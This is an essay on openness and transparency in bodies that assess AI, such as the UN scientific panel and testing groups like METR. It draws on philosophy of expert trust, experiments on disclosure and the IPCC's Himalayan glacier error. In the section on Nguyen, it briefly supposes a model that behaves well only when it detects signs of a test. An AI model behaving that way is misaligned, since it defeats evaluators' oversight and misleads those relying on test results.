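# Openness and transparency in the institutions that assess AI

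## What openness means for a body that assesses AI

An artificial intelligence (AI) assessment body is an organisation that gathers, tests or synthesises evidence about AI systems and reports it to governments or the public. Few ministers, journalists or voters can work out for themselves whether a new AI model could help someone break into a hospital's computers, or how fast such abilities are growing, so they rely on assessment bodies to tell them. How open such a body is depends on how much of its work other people can inspect and whether they can take part in it.

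Some of these bodies are panels that read and synthesise research by others. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, commissioned a series of such reports, and over 100 experts contributed to the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). The United Nations General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which published a preliminary report in July 2026. Other bodies test the models themselves. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an independent research organisation, measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and several governments have set up institutes that examine models for dangerous abilities. Observatories collect data over years. Stanford University's AI Index counts new models and records where they come from, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development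 (OECD) keeps a database of incidents involving AI.

Bodies of different kinds use each other's work. A panel may reprint an observatory's chart, and the chart may plot a tester's measurements, so a reader who wants to check the panel's work may also have to check the observatory's and the tester's.

### Why the work is hard to check

Developers, the companies and laboratories that build AI models, hold much of the evidence. The UN panel, citing the AI Index, puts the private sector's share of notable new models in 2025 at 91%. It adds that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety evaluations, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a panel that waits for peer-reviewed papers misses the newest work, because researchers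 in this field often publish outside journals and much of the newest data never leaves the companies. The interim edition of the Bletchley series, in 2024, used only published sources and had no way to take in proprietary or classified data. Readers could therefore look up its sources, but its writers knew less than the companies did. A panel that accepted confidential data would know more, but its readers would be unable to check some of its evidence.

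The models also change within months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to the UN panel. Someone who repeats a test six months later will probably be testing a different model, so the results may differ even if nobody made a mistake. By comparison, a typical assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues.

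Publishing some findings would also help people do harm. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and other advanced models found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the video-processing program FFmpeg for 16 years. Publishing the full record of such a test before the flaws were fixed would give attackers a list of weaknesses to exploit. The UN panel notes that developers gave only a select group of organisations access to these models, so most outsiders could not have rerun the test anyway.

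Secrecy can also make a result more accurate. If test questions and their answers end up in a model's training data (researchers call this contamination), the model can score well from memory. Evaluators increasingly keep their test sets private for this reason, although this leaves outsiders less able to check the results.

### Five things a body can open

Transparency here means letting outsiders see what a body did. Openness also includes ways for outsiders to take part, such as open calls for experts, consultation and review. A body can be transparent without being open. The interim edition of the Bletchley series cited published sources, which is a form of transparency, but Pouget and colleagues point out that its process had no way to receive views from the public.

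There are five things a body can open to inspection, and it may be generous with one and close with another.

For a body that assesses AI, openness starts with its evidence and data. Outsiders who have the sources or raw results can redo the calculations, look for faulty items and check whether a summary matches the evidence. The UN panel's executive summary, for example, credits self-driving chemistry laboratories with a more than tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery. Later, the panel describes the same kind of result, with a reference, as tenfold higher data throughput. These are different achievements, since a laboratory can collect ten times as many measurements without finding new materials ten times as fast. Readers can catch the discrepancy only because the panel published the longer text and named its source. Where full publication would be dangerous or would spoil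 a test, a body can still give a few vetted outsiders access. This is weaker than publication, because everyone else has to trust those outsiders, but it is much better than giving no one access.

Openness about methods matters most when a body produces numbers. An outsider who knows the method can judge whether a number measures what it is supposed to measure, and can try to reproduce it. An observatory's method largely consists of rules for counting. The AI Index counts 59 notable models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from those in China and 13 from the rest of the world, and the size of the US lead depends on what counts as notable. A tester's method covers the instructions and tools that the model received, the time limit and the scoring. A panel's method is how its members searched the literature and how much weight they gave to papers that no journal had reviewed.

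A record of deliberations and disagreements lets an outsider find out whether a confident sentence reflects agreement or a compromise. The members of the UN panel state that their report represents a broad consensus and that nobody is expected to endorse every point in it. This is candid, but it doesn't show which points some members would have removed. A brief dissent published in 2024 was more useful to readers because it showed them what to question. In it, Ireland's representative on the advisory panel for the interim Bletchley report called the report's general tone "excessively negative", as quoted by Pouget and colleagues.

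Outsiders want to know who did the work, who employs them, what interests they have declared and who funded it, so that they can look for conflicts of interest, meaning ties that could bias an expert's judgement or seem to. Names alone can reveal overlap between bodies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN panel, which cites that report several times, including for its statement that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. This is not improper, but readers need the names to see that the two reports are not independent sources. The UN panel lists its members by country but not by employer, and it names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts.

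Corrections are the easiest part of openness to forget. A dated list of errors and corrections lets an outsider check whether a body notices its mistakes, how quickly it fixes them, and whether any correction changed a conclusion. The UN panel's executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, and compares with 1940. The title of the paper cited there covers 1940 to 2018, so the error is probably in the summary. Any long document written in three months will contain small errors like this, but readers can learn something about the panel from how it handles this one.

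### Trust, trustworthiness and three tests of advice

A body is trustworthy if it is reliable, honest and competent, but the people who rely on it may trust it when it is not, or distrust it when it is. A survey that finds high trust is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the body's work. Opening the five things above gives outsiders the means to check whether the body is trustworthy. Whether it also makes people trust the body more is a separate, empirical question.

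A widely used account of what audiences want from scientific advice comes from research on sustainable development. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, looked at water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. They wanted to know why decision makers so often ignore good science. Their answer, which they carried into a journal article the next year, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), was that information needs three attributes at once:

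- Salience is relevance to the choices that somebody actually faces. A farmer needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much of it there will be, and advice that arrives after the decision has no salience however good it is.
- Credibility is scientific plausibility and technical adequacy in the eyes of the user.
- Legitimacy is the user's belief that the process was unbiased and fair, and that it took account of the values and concerns of the people affected.

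A body can have one of these attributes and lack another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that interested scientists. Its main audience, the countries in the biodiversity convention, had little interest in those questions and largely ignored the assessment, regardless of its credibility. The IPCC's founders also put credibility first, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but participants from developing countries soon asked why it included so few of their scientists and perspectives. Cash and colleagues conclude that advice is likely to fail if it falls below a threshold on any one attribute, even if it does very well on the other two.

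Their most useful observation here is that most users cannot evaluate the science, so they judge credibility by proxies: who took part, whether the process let interests override evidence, and whether the organisation has been right before. Opening a body's membership, deliberations and corrections gives people better proxies. Salience depends mostly on the participatory side of openness. Asking ministers and others at the start what they need to know might help a report answer their questions, whereas publishing more documents will not.

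The attributes also conflict with each other. Involving decision makers makes experts more likely to address the right questions, but it can make the answers look political. Pouget and colleagues find the same conflict in AI, where wide participation slows the work and strict reliance on peer review excludes the companies' current data. They doubt that any single institution can satisfy all these demands, so they recommend two reports, a broad one that UN member states help to write and a faster, narrower one led by independent scientists.

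The evidence for the framework consists of case studies, more than 30 of them according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on eruption warnings. Case studies can show that advice failed where an attribute was missing, but they are poor at showing how much each attribute contributes. All three attributes are also perceptions, which is why Cash and colleagues call them attributions. They note that a farmer in Zimbabwe and a member of the US Congress may judge the same advice differently. A body could score well with every audience and still be wrong, so credibility in this sense is no substitute for trustworthiness.

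### Checking one sentence

The UN panel writes in its executive summary that, according to one study, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. It infers that, if this continues, AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. How soon depends on where in that range the doubling time falls. Task length would grow eightfold in a year if it doubled every four months, but only a little over threefold if it doubled every seven. Moving from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month, which are about twenty times as long, would take about 17 months at the faster rate and 30 at the slower.

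A reader needs to find the study to check the sentence, but the sentence gives no reference. A chart later in the report shows METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The chart gives a doubling time of 6.6 months at first and 4.6 months from October 2024. The panel adapted it from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data on AI, which took the measurements from METR. So the claim seems to have started with METR, which tests models, and reached the panel through Epoch AI. The reference list also includes a METR post from March 2025, a conference paper on measuring long software tasks and a METR web page from May 2026, and the "one study" could be any of these.

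If the chart is the source, its figures of 4.6 and 6.6 months were rounded outward to four and seven in the summary. The chart shows two successive speeds, the later one faster, but in the summary they look like the margin of error around a single speed. An official who wants the current rate should use the lower figure, but one who has read only the summary may well use the middle of the range.

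With the study in hand, the reader would still need several more things.

- The task list. "Certain software tasks" could mean anything from fixing a typing error to building a program. A reader would want to see whether the tasks resemble paid work, how many of them are long, and whether solutions were already public. Some of the list may have to stay private to prevent contamination, in which case a description and a few samples would help.
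- The human timings. Somebody had to decide how long each task takes a skilled person, and it matters who the people were, how well they knew the material and what happened to the attempts they abandoned. Not every error here would matter equally. If all the timings were twice too long, every task length would double and the doubling time would stay exactly the same. If the timings were too long mainly for the long tasks, progress would look faster than it is.
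- The scoring rule. This covers what counts as completing a task and the success rate at which the horizon is read off. The panel's sentence gives neither. A system that finishes a four-hour task half the time is not one that many employers would leave alone with it.
- The fitting method. A doubling time is the slope of a line through a set of models, and somebody chose which models to include and where to put the bend. With the underlying data a reader could move the bend away from October 2024, or fit one straight line, and see how far the answer shifts. The recent stretch is short, so one or two models could move it a lot.
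- Who paid. The panel names its own donors but not the funders of the studies it cites, which is normal for a reference list, so the reader would have to ask METR, and ask as well whether developers supplied money or free access to models. The interests are not obvious in advance: a company that sells AI and a charity that warns about it could both prefer a short doubling time. Knowing the funder would not show that the figure is wrong, but it would help a reader decide which of the choices above to examine first.

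## Does openness make people trust experts?

Few officials will ever check a doubling time in the way just described. Most will decide whether to believe it based on what they know about the people who produced it. Philosophers disagree about whether openness helps outsiders make that decision well, and psychologists have tested in experiments whether it makes people more trusting. But if an institution does poor work, opening its files ought to make people trust it less.

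### Judging experts without being one

Many later writers on the subject start from Goldman's philosophy paper *Experts* (2001), which considers a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and has no time to learn the field. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman disagrees, because a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. Similarly, a juror who did not see the crime can find out whether an eyewitness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

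He lists five kinds of evidence for judging experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, what others in the field think of them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track record.

Laypeople have trouble using experts' arguments because only a specialist can check most of the claims in them. But if one side answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some sign of who knows the subject better, even to a listener who can't tell whether the answers are right. The sign is weak, because a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than she is. It is also available only if somebody publishes both the objections and the replies, as a body does when it releases its reviewers' comments with its responses.

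The number of experts who endorse a claim is a less reliable guide to its truth than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and argues that even a thousand of them would not make his opinion more credible. He shows why with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The weight of an expert's endorsement is the probability that she would give it if the claim were true, divided by the probability that she would give it if the claim were false. If she endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, her endorsement has a weight of four, which moves a listener from even odds to 80% confidence. A second expert who is equally good and works separately multiplies the weight by four again, to 16, and raises confidence to 94%. But a second expert who repeats whatever she says would agree with her whether the claim was true or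 false, so the weight stays at four and confidence stays at 80%.

Even a second expert who follows the first only 40% of the time adds nothing if he does so regardless of whether she is right. His agreement counts only if he is more likely to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong. That could be because he ran his own experiment, or because he checked her reasons for flaws and would have spoken up if he had found one.

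METR's measurements reached the UN panel through Epoch AI. An official who sees them in all three places has only one source, unless Epoch AI or the panel checked them and would have dropped them if they were wrong. To find out whether that happened, the official needs each body to describe its checks.

A layperson can often learn about an expert's interests more easily than about anything else on the list. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may have sponsored more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't show how much bias the money caused, but it is large enough that a reader should want to know the sponsor. A bias that runs through a whole field is much harder to spot. If everyone in a specialty exaggerates its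 findings to attract funding, disclosing each member's shareholdings won't reveal it.

An expert's past record may be the best evidence of their expertise. An ordinary person in 2000 had no way to check a prediction that there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will know whether it came true. Someone who gets many such predictions right must know something. Claims about what AI models will be able to do next year are unusually well suited to this test because people can check them soon. Claims about rare disasters are hard to test this way. If a body warns that a model could help a terrorist and governments then restrict the model, nobody finds out whether the body was right.

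Goldman writes about how laypeople should reason, and he doesn't argue that institutions must publish more. His list still supports openness, because an institution can release or withhold most of the evidence on it: objections and replies, the sources behind an agreement, financial ties, and past predictions. But using this evidence takes some skill. For example, telling whether two teams worked independently can require knowing whether they both relied on the same software.

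### Critics who check on the public's behalf

Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, points out that most people rarely judge experts on their own. They take their cue from what he calls trust proxies, such as a parliamentary committee, a newspaper, a campaign group or a randomly selected panel of citizens who have studied the question. A proxy needs to know enough about the work to tell good conduct from bad, and to have interests close to those of the people who rely on it, but it doesn't need to be an expert.

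Moore's example is ACT UP, the AIDS activist group. Its members did not reject medical science, but they objected to how researchers ran clinical trials, and they learned enough to argue their case. Moore suggests that such exchanges can teach both sides something and lead to better science, which is a stronger claim than saying that outsiders can catch fraud. When work is unfinished, as the testing of AI plainly is, critics may improve it even if they start with a poor understanding of how it works. If experts had already found the best available answer, outside criticism could only waste their time.

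In this account, distrust is useful because people who distrust an institution examine it more closely, and their scrutiny can lead to safeguards that make good conduct more likely. So openness could make an institution more trustworthy without increasing public trust in it.

Moore admits that people who rely on proxies still have to choose them well. Two citizens who follow different newspapers may form opposite views of the same published file. Suitable proxies for AI testing are also hard to find, because they need technical skill, time and access to the models, and many of the people with the skill work for developers.

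### A right to know the grounds

Some people defend openness as an obligation rather than for its results. One example is *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026), an opinion article on the bioethics site Impact Ethics. It argues that when institutions withhold information for people's own good, or present a decision as settled although the science was uncertain, people cannot follow the reasoning behind rules that affect them, and better messaging doesn't make up for this.

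Moore recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients of a cancer diagnosis. Some feared, without good evidence, that the news would lead to suicides. Few people today would accept that practice even if it made patients trust their doctors more, because patients need the diagnosis to make decisions about their own lives.

The comparison fits AI assessment only in part. A panel or testing institute usually advises rather than decides, so the duty to give reasons falls first on the government that acts on the advice. But the government can't explain its decision unless the adviser explains the advice. The duty also has limits, which its defenders would presumably accept. A right to know why a regulator restricted a model doesn't include access to instructions for misusing it.

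Impact Ethics adds that limiting transparency to protect trust often destroys that trust. This is a prediction about how people react, so unlike an argument about obligations, it needs evidence of their reactions.

### Information that nobody can check

O'Neill (2002) made the best-known case against transparency in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from a series of BBC lectures. British public bodies had been publishing more about themselves, in league tables, targets, minutes and annual reports, yet people kept telling pollsters that they trusted these bodies less. She argues that transparency removes secrecy, but that deception is what damages trust. Families and friends trust each other while keeping a great deal private, and publishing more doesn't stop anyone from lying.

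She thinks people need information that they can trace to a particular source and check, ideally by questioning the source. Releasing large numbers of unsorted documents makes this harder. People who know that the public will read their words may also "massage the truth", which makes the documents worse. For example, a head teacher who expects a pupil to see a reference writes a bland one. She also notes that reading extra copies of the same newspaper doesn't make a story more credible, which is an everyday version of Goldman's point about followers.

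Some of this evidence is weak. Even if trust fell while transparency rose, that doesn't show that one caused the other, and O'Neill herself gives good reasons to doubt that trust fell at all. People say they distrust the police and then call them in an emergency, or complain about hospital consultants and then complain again when their operation is late. She concludes that polls show a culture of suspicion more than a refusal to trust. If she is right, the same polls are poor evidence that openness has failed.

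Her objection to unusable disclosure still holds. If a testing institute puts 10,000 pages of model transcripts online with no index and no account of how staff scored them, the public has almost no basis for judging its work. A two-page summary that links every number to its source would be more useful. She still wants institutions to face scrutiny, and proposes "intelligent accountability". Professionals would explain what they did, including their failures, to independent people with enough time and experience to judge it. Those people would then report what they found.

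### Audiences with the wrong picture of science

The philosopher Stephen John makes a more radical attack in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, where he denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be open, transparent, sincere or honest. His reasoning deserves a proper hearing, even though his conclusion sounds like a defence of lying. Moore sets out the reasoning and then answers it.

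Someone who accepts a scientific claim on trust assumes that claims meeting scientific standards deserve belief, and that scientific institutions work well enough for their announcements to meet those standards. Disputes today are mostly about the institutions. Climate sceptics, for instance, tend to accept the standards but doubt that climate scientists keep to them. People judge whether the institutions work by comparing what they see with their idea of how science ought to look, and that idea is often badly wrong. When they see real science, they may reject sound findings, as John thinks some did after climate scientists' emails were leaked in 2009.

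The same thing could happen with AI tests. Suppose a tester's log shows that staff threw out three of 40 runs because the software crashed, then argued about whether to count a half-finished answer. Another tester would consider this routine, but a reader who thinks scientists follow a fixed procedure might conclude that the staff were choosing their results.

John advises experts to "well-lead" their audience, a benevolent version of misleading it. They should bring people to the best-supported belief, even if that means glossing over complications or sounding more precise than they are. Plenty of experts already do this. Moore quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who hears a wide range of views on trade agreements at academic seminars but sees colleagues drop the caveats in public to avoid helping opponents of trade.

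He would replace the usual duties with a ban on "wishful speaking", which roughly means asserting something because of the effect one wants it to have rather than because it meets the standards of evidence. *Scientific deceit* (2018) develops the idea using the example of medical research that drug companies secretly manage. An AI institute that exaggerated a risk to get a bigger budget would break this rule, though one that left out a real but confusing uncertainty might not.

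Moore's main reply is that well-leading works only if the audience doesn't know about it. It also requires an audience that already trusts the expert, but in the hard cases people start out suspicious. If they discover what the expert left out, they have both the confusing facts and evidence of concealment. His other reply is that the danger comes from exposing raw information with no one to interpret it. A parliamentary inquiry or a competent journalist can explain that discarding crashed runs is normal, much as John explains to his readers why the climate emails looked worse than they were. Kelsall's *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* also rejects the view that experts may limit openness, or even lie, to sustain trust in science.

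AI assessment bodies would be especially unwise to try well-leading, because developers have both the motive and the technical skill to find whatever a critical report glossed over. So do campaigners who think the report was too lenient on developers. John is more convincing about the release of working records. A body that publishes its logs should expect some readers to misunderstand them and explain in advance what normal work looks like.

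### Experts who change their reasons

The objections so far concern what disclosure does to the audience. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, is more worried about what it does to the experts. He starts from O'Neill's remark about massaging the truth and builds an argument in four steps:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts cannot assess many of the real reasons for those actions.
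3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that non-experts cannot understand an expert's real reasons. Those reasons may be fully written down but too technical for them to follow, like the grounds for preferring one climate model to another. Sometimes even the expert cannot write them down. An experienced paediatrician, for example, can tell at a glance from a baby's colour, movement and eye contact that it needs help, before she can say exactly what she noticed.

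Nguyen describes three ways experts may respond to demands for openness. The first, which he calls deception, is to invent a reason. A doctor who acts on instinct may write a made-up reason on the form, so that the record is false but the treatment is unchanged. Second, if overseers can check the record, experts may limit themselves to actions they can justify in public. The US arts endowment, which Congress criticised because the plays it funded sold few tickets, could have considered only plays with reasonable sales and picked the best of those. In the third and worst case, experts adopt the public justification as their goal, and the endowment would pick whichever plays will sell the most tickets.

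His examples come from real institutions. Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, long relied on how little they spent on overheads, so charities cut staff they needed. The US State Department scored other countries' efforts against sex trafficking by arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would score worse. Administrators at American law schools at first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other values, but within a decade most seemed to have made the ranking their main goal.

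In AI testing, the pressure would favour work that produces a clean score. After weeks with a model, an experienced evaluator may suspect that it behaves well only when there are signs of a test, long before she can show this with numbers. If everything she publishes has to convince a sceptical outsider, she may leave the suspicion out. Over time, her institute may hire people who are good at building scoreable tests instead of people who are good at forming such suspicions.

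This is a serious argument, but it is limited because nearly all its examples involve an overseer who reduced complicated work to one simple measure, with money or reputation depending on the result. Nguyen chose such cases on purpose, as the most intrusive form of transparency. Publishing the full reasoning behind a judgement, and labelling it as a judgement, puts much less pressure on experts than a league table does. An institute could report the evaluator's suspicion, say how confident she is, and let other testers investigate it.

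Nguyen also accepts that unexplained expert judgement can conceal bias and favouritism. He thinks close surveillance is most justified when the experts are likely to be biased and the overseers are careful and well-intentioned, but he offers no general solution. The economist Andrea Prat, whom Moore cites, suggests that clients should judge fund managers by their returns and not ask about their strategy, because managers who must explain themselves do what sounds sensible to the client. AI forecasters could also be judged by their results, at least for predictions that fall due within a year or two. Warnings about rare harms can't be checked this way, so outsiders have to examine the process behind them.

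### Open to whom, and for what?

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for several practices. The philosopher Kevin Elliott has classified the kinds of transparency in science by, among other things, what scientists disclose, to whom and why. Nguyen uses a simplified version, which distinguishes whether information goes to other experts or to the general public, and whether it is meant to let them assess the work or reuse it. A programmer who publishes code for others to build on is transparent in a different sense from a hospital that publishes its waiting times.

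Nguyen's argument applies fully only where the public assesses expert work. When an epidemiologist gives her data to another epidemiologist, she can also give her real reasons, because her colleague will understand them. Moore mostly defends scrutiny by people who have taken the trouble to learn. He doesn't object to O'Neill's independent judges, who would do much the same job as his trust proxies. John's advice is about how experts should speak to laypeople, and a scientist could follow it while giving her rivals all her data.

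So an assessment body could satisfy most of these writers by giving other specialists nearly everything and giving the public a short, accurate account with sources that an intermediary can trace. John would still want some caveats left out of the public account, but a determined specialist could then publish them in a newspaper.

Peer review does little to reassure people who distrust a whole profession. Nguyen describes a university that has one philosophy department check another's work. This reassures someone who suspects that a particular department has gone wrong, but not a state legislator who thinks that all philosophy is worthless. AI assessment has similar critics. Some think that the people who study AI risk exaggerate it, and others think that the whole field is too close to the companies. Neither group is likely to read the data or to be much reassured by peer review from within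 the field. An outside reviewer, such as a statistician or an auditor with no stake in AI, might reassure them, but would need access to the records and some help understanding them.

### What the experiments found

Several of these arguments predict how people will react to disclosure, and researchers have tested some of the predictions. The results make sense only if we distinguish between trust in a claim, trust in the person or institution making it, and trust in science in general.

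Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues (2022), in *Open science and public trust in science*, asked whether the German public trusts research more when scientists make their materials, data and code available to everyone. A survey of 504 people and an experiment with 588 both gave evidence that it does, although the experiment's results were less consistent. The researchers also expected openness to repair some of the damage that private funding does to trust, but found no evidence that it did. That is discouraging for any assessment body that takes developers' money and hopes to make up for the lost trust by publishing data.

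In these studies people learned that scientists had been open, which is different from learning what the openness revealed. *Lying increases trust in science*, a recent theoretical article, centers on this distinction. It argues that transparency raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, so the surest way for scientists to gain trust would be to report only good news, lying if necessary. The article treats this as a problem and, like John, blames the public's false belief that science is infallible. John would have experts work around that belief, but the article recommends correcting it through education.

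*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figure was. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, rather than as a numerical range. This is fairly direct evidence against hiding error margins to keep the public's trust. A body that reports a doubling time of "four to seven months" probably loses very little trust by giving a range, provided that the range is a real margin of error.

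Vaccines are a harder test, because the authorities want people to take them. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read a clear description of a vaccine with unfavourable features, some read a clear description of one with favourable features, and some read a vague, reassuring message. The clear unfavourable description made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. The vague message did not make people more willing, and it left them with less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

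This may not contradict the claim that bad news lowers trust, because the bad news was about the vaccine and not the health authorities. An authority that reports a product's faults gives people a reason to think it is honest, but if it reports its own mistakes, it also gives them a reason to think it is careless. If so, an AI institute should gain trust by publishing a model's failures and may lose some by publishing its own errors, at least at first. It would still have to publish its errors, because people who rely on a wrong figure need to know it is wrong.

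None of these experiments involved a body that assesses AI, and AI differs from vaccines in ways that could affect the results. Most people have never heard of these bodies, so they have little trust in them to lose. The studies also mostly record what people say after reading a short text, so O'Neill's doubts about polls apply to them too. They can't show how readers react when they discover years later that somebody withheld information from them.

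The most awkward result for advocates of disclosure comes from an experiment that measured behaviour. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005; a different Moore) asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar seen briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could look at the jar more closely, advised them. When advisers earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high estimates and the estimators did not know this, they suggested about $20. When the estimators did know, the advisers suggested about $24. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they ended up worse off than if nobody had told them about the conflict of interest.

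The researchers offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Some may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount what they said, and some may have felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned. An expert on a standing panel has more reason for restraint than a student advising on a jar of coins, because she has a reputation to protect and colleagues who read her drafts. But the experiment suggests that publishing a declaration of interests is a poor substitute for keeping a person with a conflict away from the question, because readers can't tell from the declaration how much to discount that person's advice.

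## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change after 2010

The IPCC had to face many of these questions in public. In November 2009 someone released a large collection of climate scientists' private emails, and in January 2010 newspapers reported that the IPCC's latest assessment contained a false claim about the Himalayas. The panel called in outside reviewers and then rewrote many of its rules, opening much of its work but keeping some of the most sensitive parts closed.

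Volunteer scientists assess published research for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Its three working groups cover the physical science of climate, the effects of warming on people and nature, and ways to limit warming. The panel's members are governments, which agree the outline of each report and approve its summary.

### How the glacier error got through

The second working group's 2007 report put a "very high" likelihood on Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035, or perhaps sooner, if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The working group cited a 2005 report by the conservation organization WWF. No journal had reviewed that report or the sources behind it. Leake and Hastings (2010) reported in *UN Climate Chief Admits Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers Warning* that the 2035 date came from a news story in the magazine New Scientist. That story relied on a 1999 interview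 with one scientist, according to Vaughan (2010) in *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim*.

Several reviewers noticed problems with the text, according to the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), which examined the comments on the drafts. None of the six experts who read the section in the first draft criticised it. On the second draft, one reviewer pointed out that the text had the glaciers vanishing by 2035 but also covering 100,000 square kilometres in that year. The IPCC authors noted "Missed to clarify this one" and did not change the text. Another reviewer, Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University, doubted the claim for the western Himalaya, where measurements suggested that some large glaciers were growing, and named papers to consult. The authors replied that they had been unable to get hold of them.

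The Indian government objected to the claim in the draft summary for policymakers, calling it "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference or should be removed. The claim disappeared from that summary but stayed in the chapter and in a longer technical summary. Each chapter had review editors to make sure that the authors dealt with comments. This chapter's editors let both expert objections pass, perhaps partly because its second draft had drawn 671 comments.

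The InterAcademy Council could trace all this because the IPCC had kept every comment and the authors' reply to it. But keeping this record had not prevented the error, and the press took almost three years to report it.

The correction was slow too. On 19 January 2010, climate scientists conceded in RealClimate's *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010) that the statement was incorrect and lacked a proper reference. The same day, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, told reporters that the evidence for climate change was overwhelming even if the panel had "slipped up on one number", according to AFP's *UN climate panel admits Himalaya glacier data poorly substantiated* (2010). In a statement a day later, the panel's leaders first defended a different passage about mountain glaciers as "robust", then conceded that one paragraph in a 938-page report relied on "poorly substantiated estimates"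 and regretted that IPCC authors had not applied the panel's standards properly (IPCC, 2010). The statement never mentions 2035, so a reader who had not seen the news could not have known which date was wrong.

The InterAcademy Council complained that this response came more than a month after the error was widely publicised and did not say whether the IPCC would issue an erratum. The panel's leaders blamed a vacant press post and the fact that the working groups had disbanded once their reports were out. A Dutch government agency that checked the report found its main conclusions unaffected, which supported Pachauri's point about the science. But he had not explained how the number got into the report, which was what people were asking.

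### The stolen emails

The emails came from the University of East Anglia in Britain, and many of the people who wrote them had contributed to IPCC reports. Critics said the emails showed scientists misrepresenting data. An inquiry led by Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, reported in July 2010 that it did not doubt the scientists' rigour and honesty, but found that they and the university had repeatedly failed to be open enough, especially in answering freedom-of-information requests. A House of Commons committee had already urged climate scientists to publish their raw data and computer code.

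John argues that the affair shows the danger of letting laypeople see how scientists really work. The inquiry's findings suggest that withholding data was also dangerous. Some of the most damaging emails discussed how to avoid giving data to critics, and the scientists would have had no reason to write them if they had published the data.

### The outside review and the rules that followed

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. The council's committee of 12, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, had about four months and took evidence from more than 400 people. The UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent organisations, paid for much of the work. The council named the experts who reviewed its draft report but kept the draft and their comments confidential,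 so this review was less open than the IPCC's review of the glacier chapter had been.

The committee judged the IPCC's process successful overall. Many of the committee's complaints were that people had not followed existing rules, and others were that rules were missing. The IPCC had no formal criteria for choosing authors, for example, and no policy on their conflicts of interest. It also had nobody with the authority to respond to a crisis between the panel's annual meetings.

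The committee rejected the simplest response to the glacier error, a ban on sources that no journal had reviewed, because it would exclude too much useful information. In the IPCC's third assessment, journal articles made up 84% of Working Group I's references but only 36% of Working Group III's, since much of what is known about energy and industry appears in reports by companies and agencies. The committee asked instead for clearer limits. The current procedures (IPCC 2018) treat newspapers and magazines as generally invalid sources and rule out blogs and personal communications. These rules would exclude the magazine story and the interview but not the WWF report that the authors cited, so the authors would still have had to check where its figure came from.

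The IPCC (2011) also added a protocol for handling possible errors to its procedures. The responsible working group investigates a suspected mistake and publishes an erratum if it confirms the mistake. The protocol covers factual errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, and excludes later discoveries and differences of interpretation. Without that limit, opponents could reopen any finding whenever a new paper appeared. A weakness is that the people who judge a complaint are largely those who wrote or oversaw the text.

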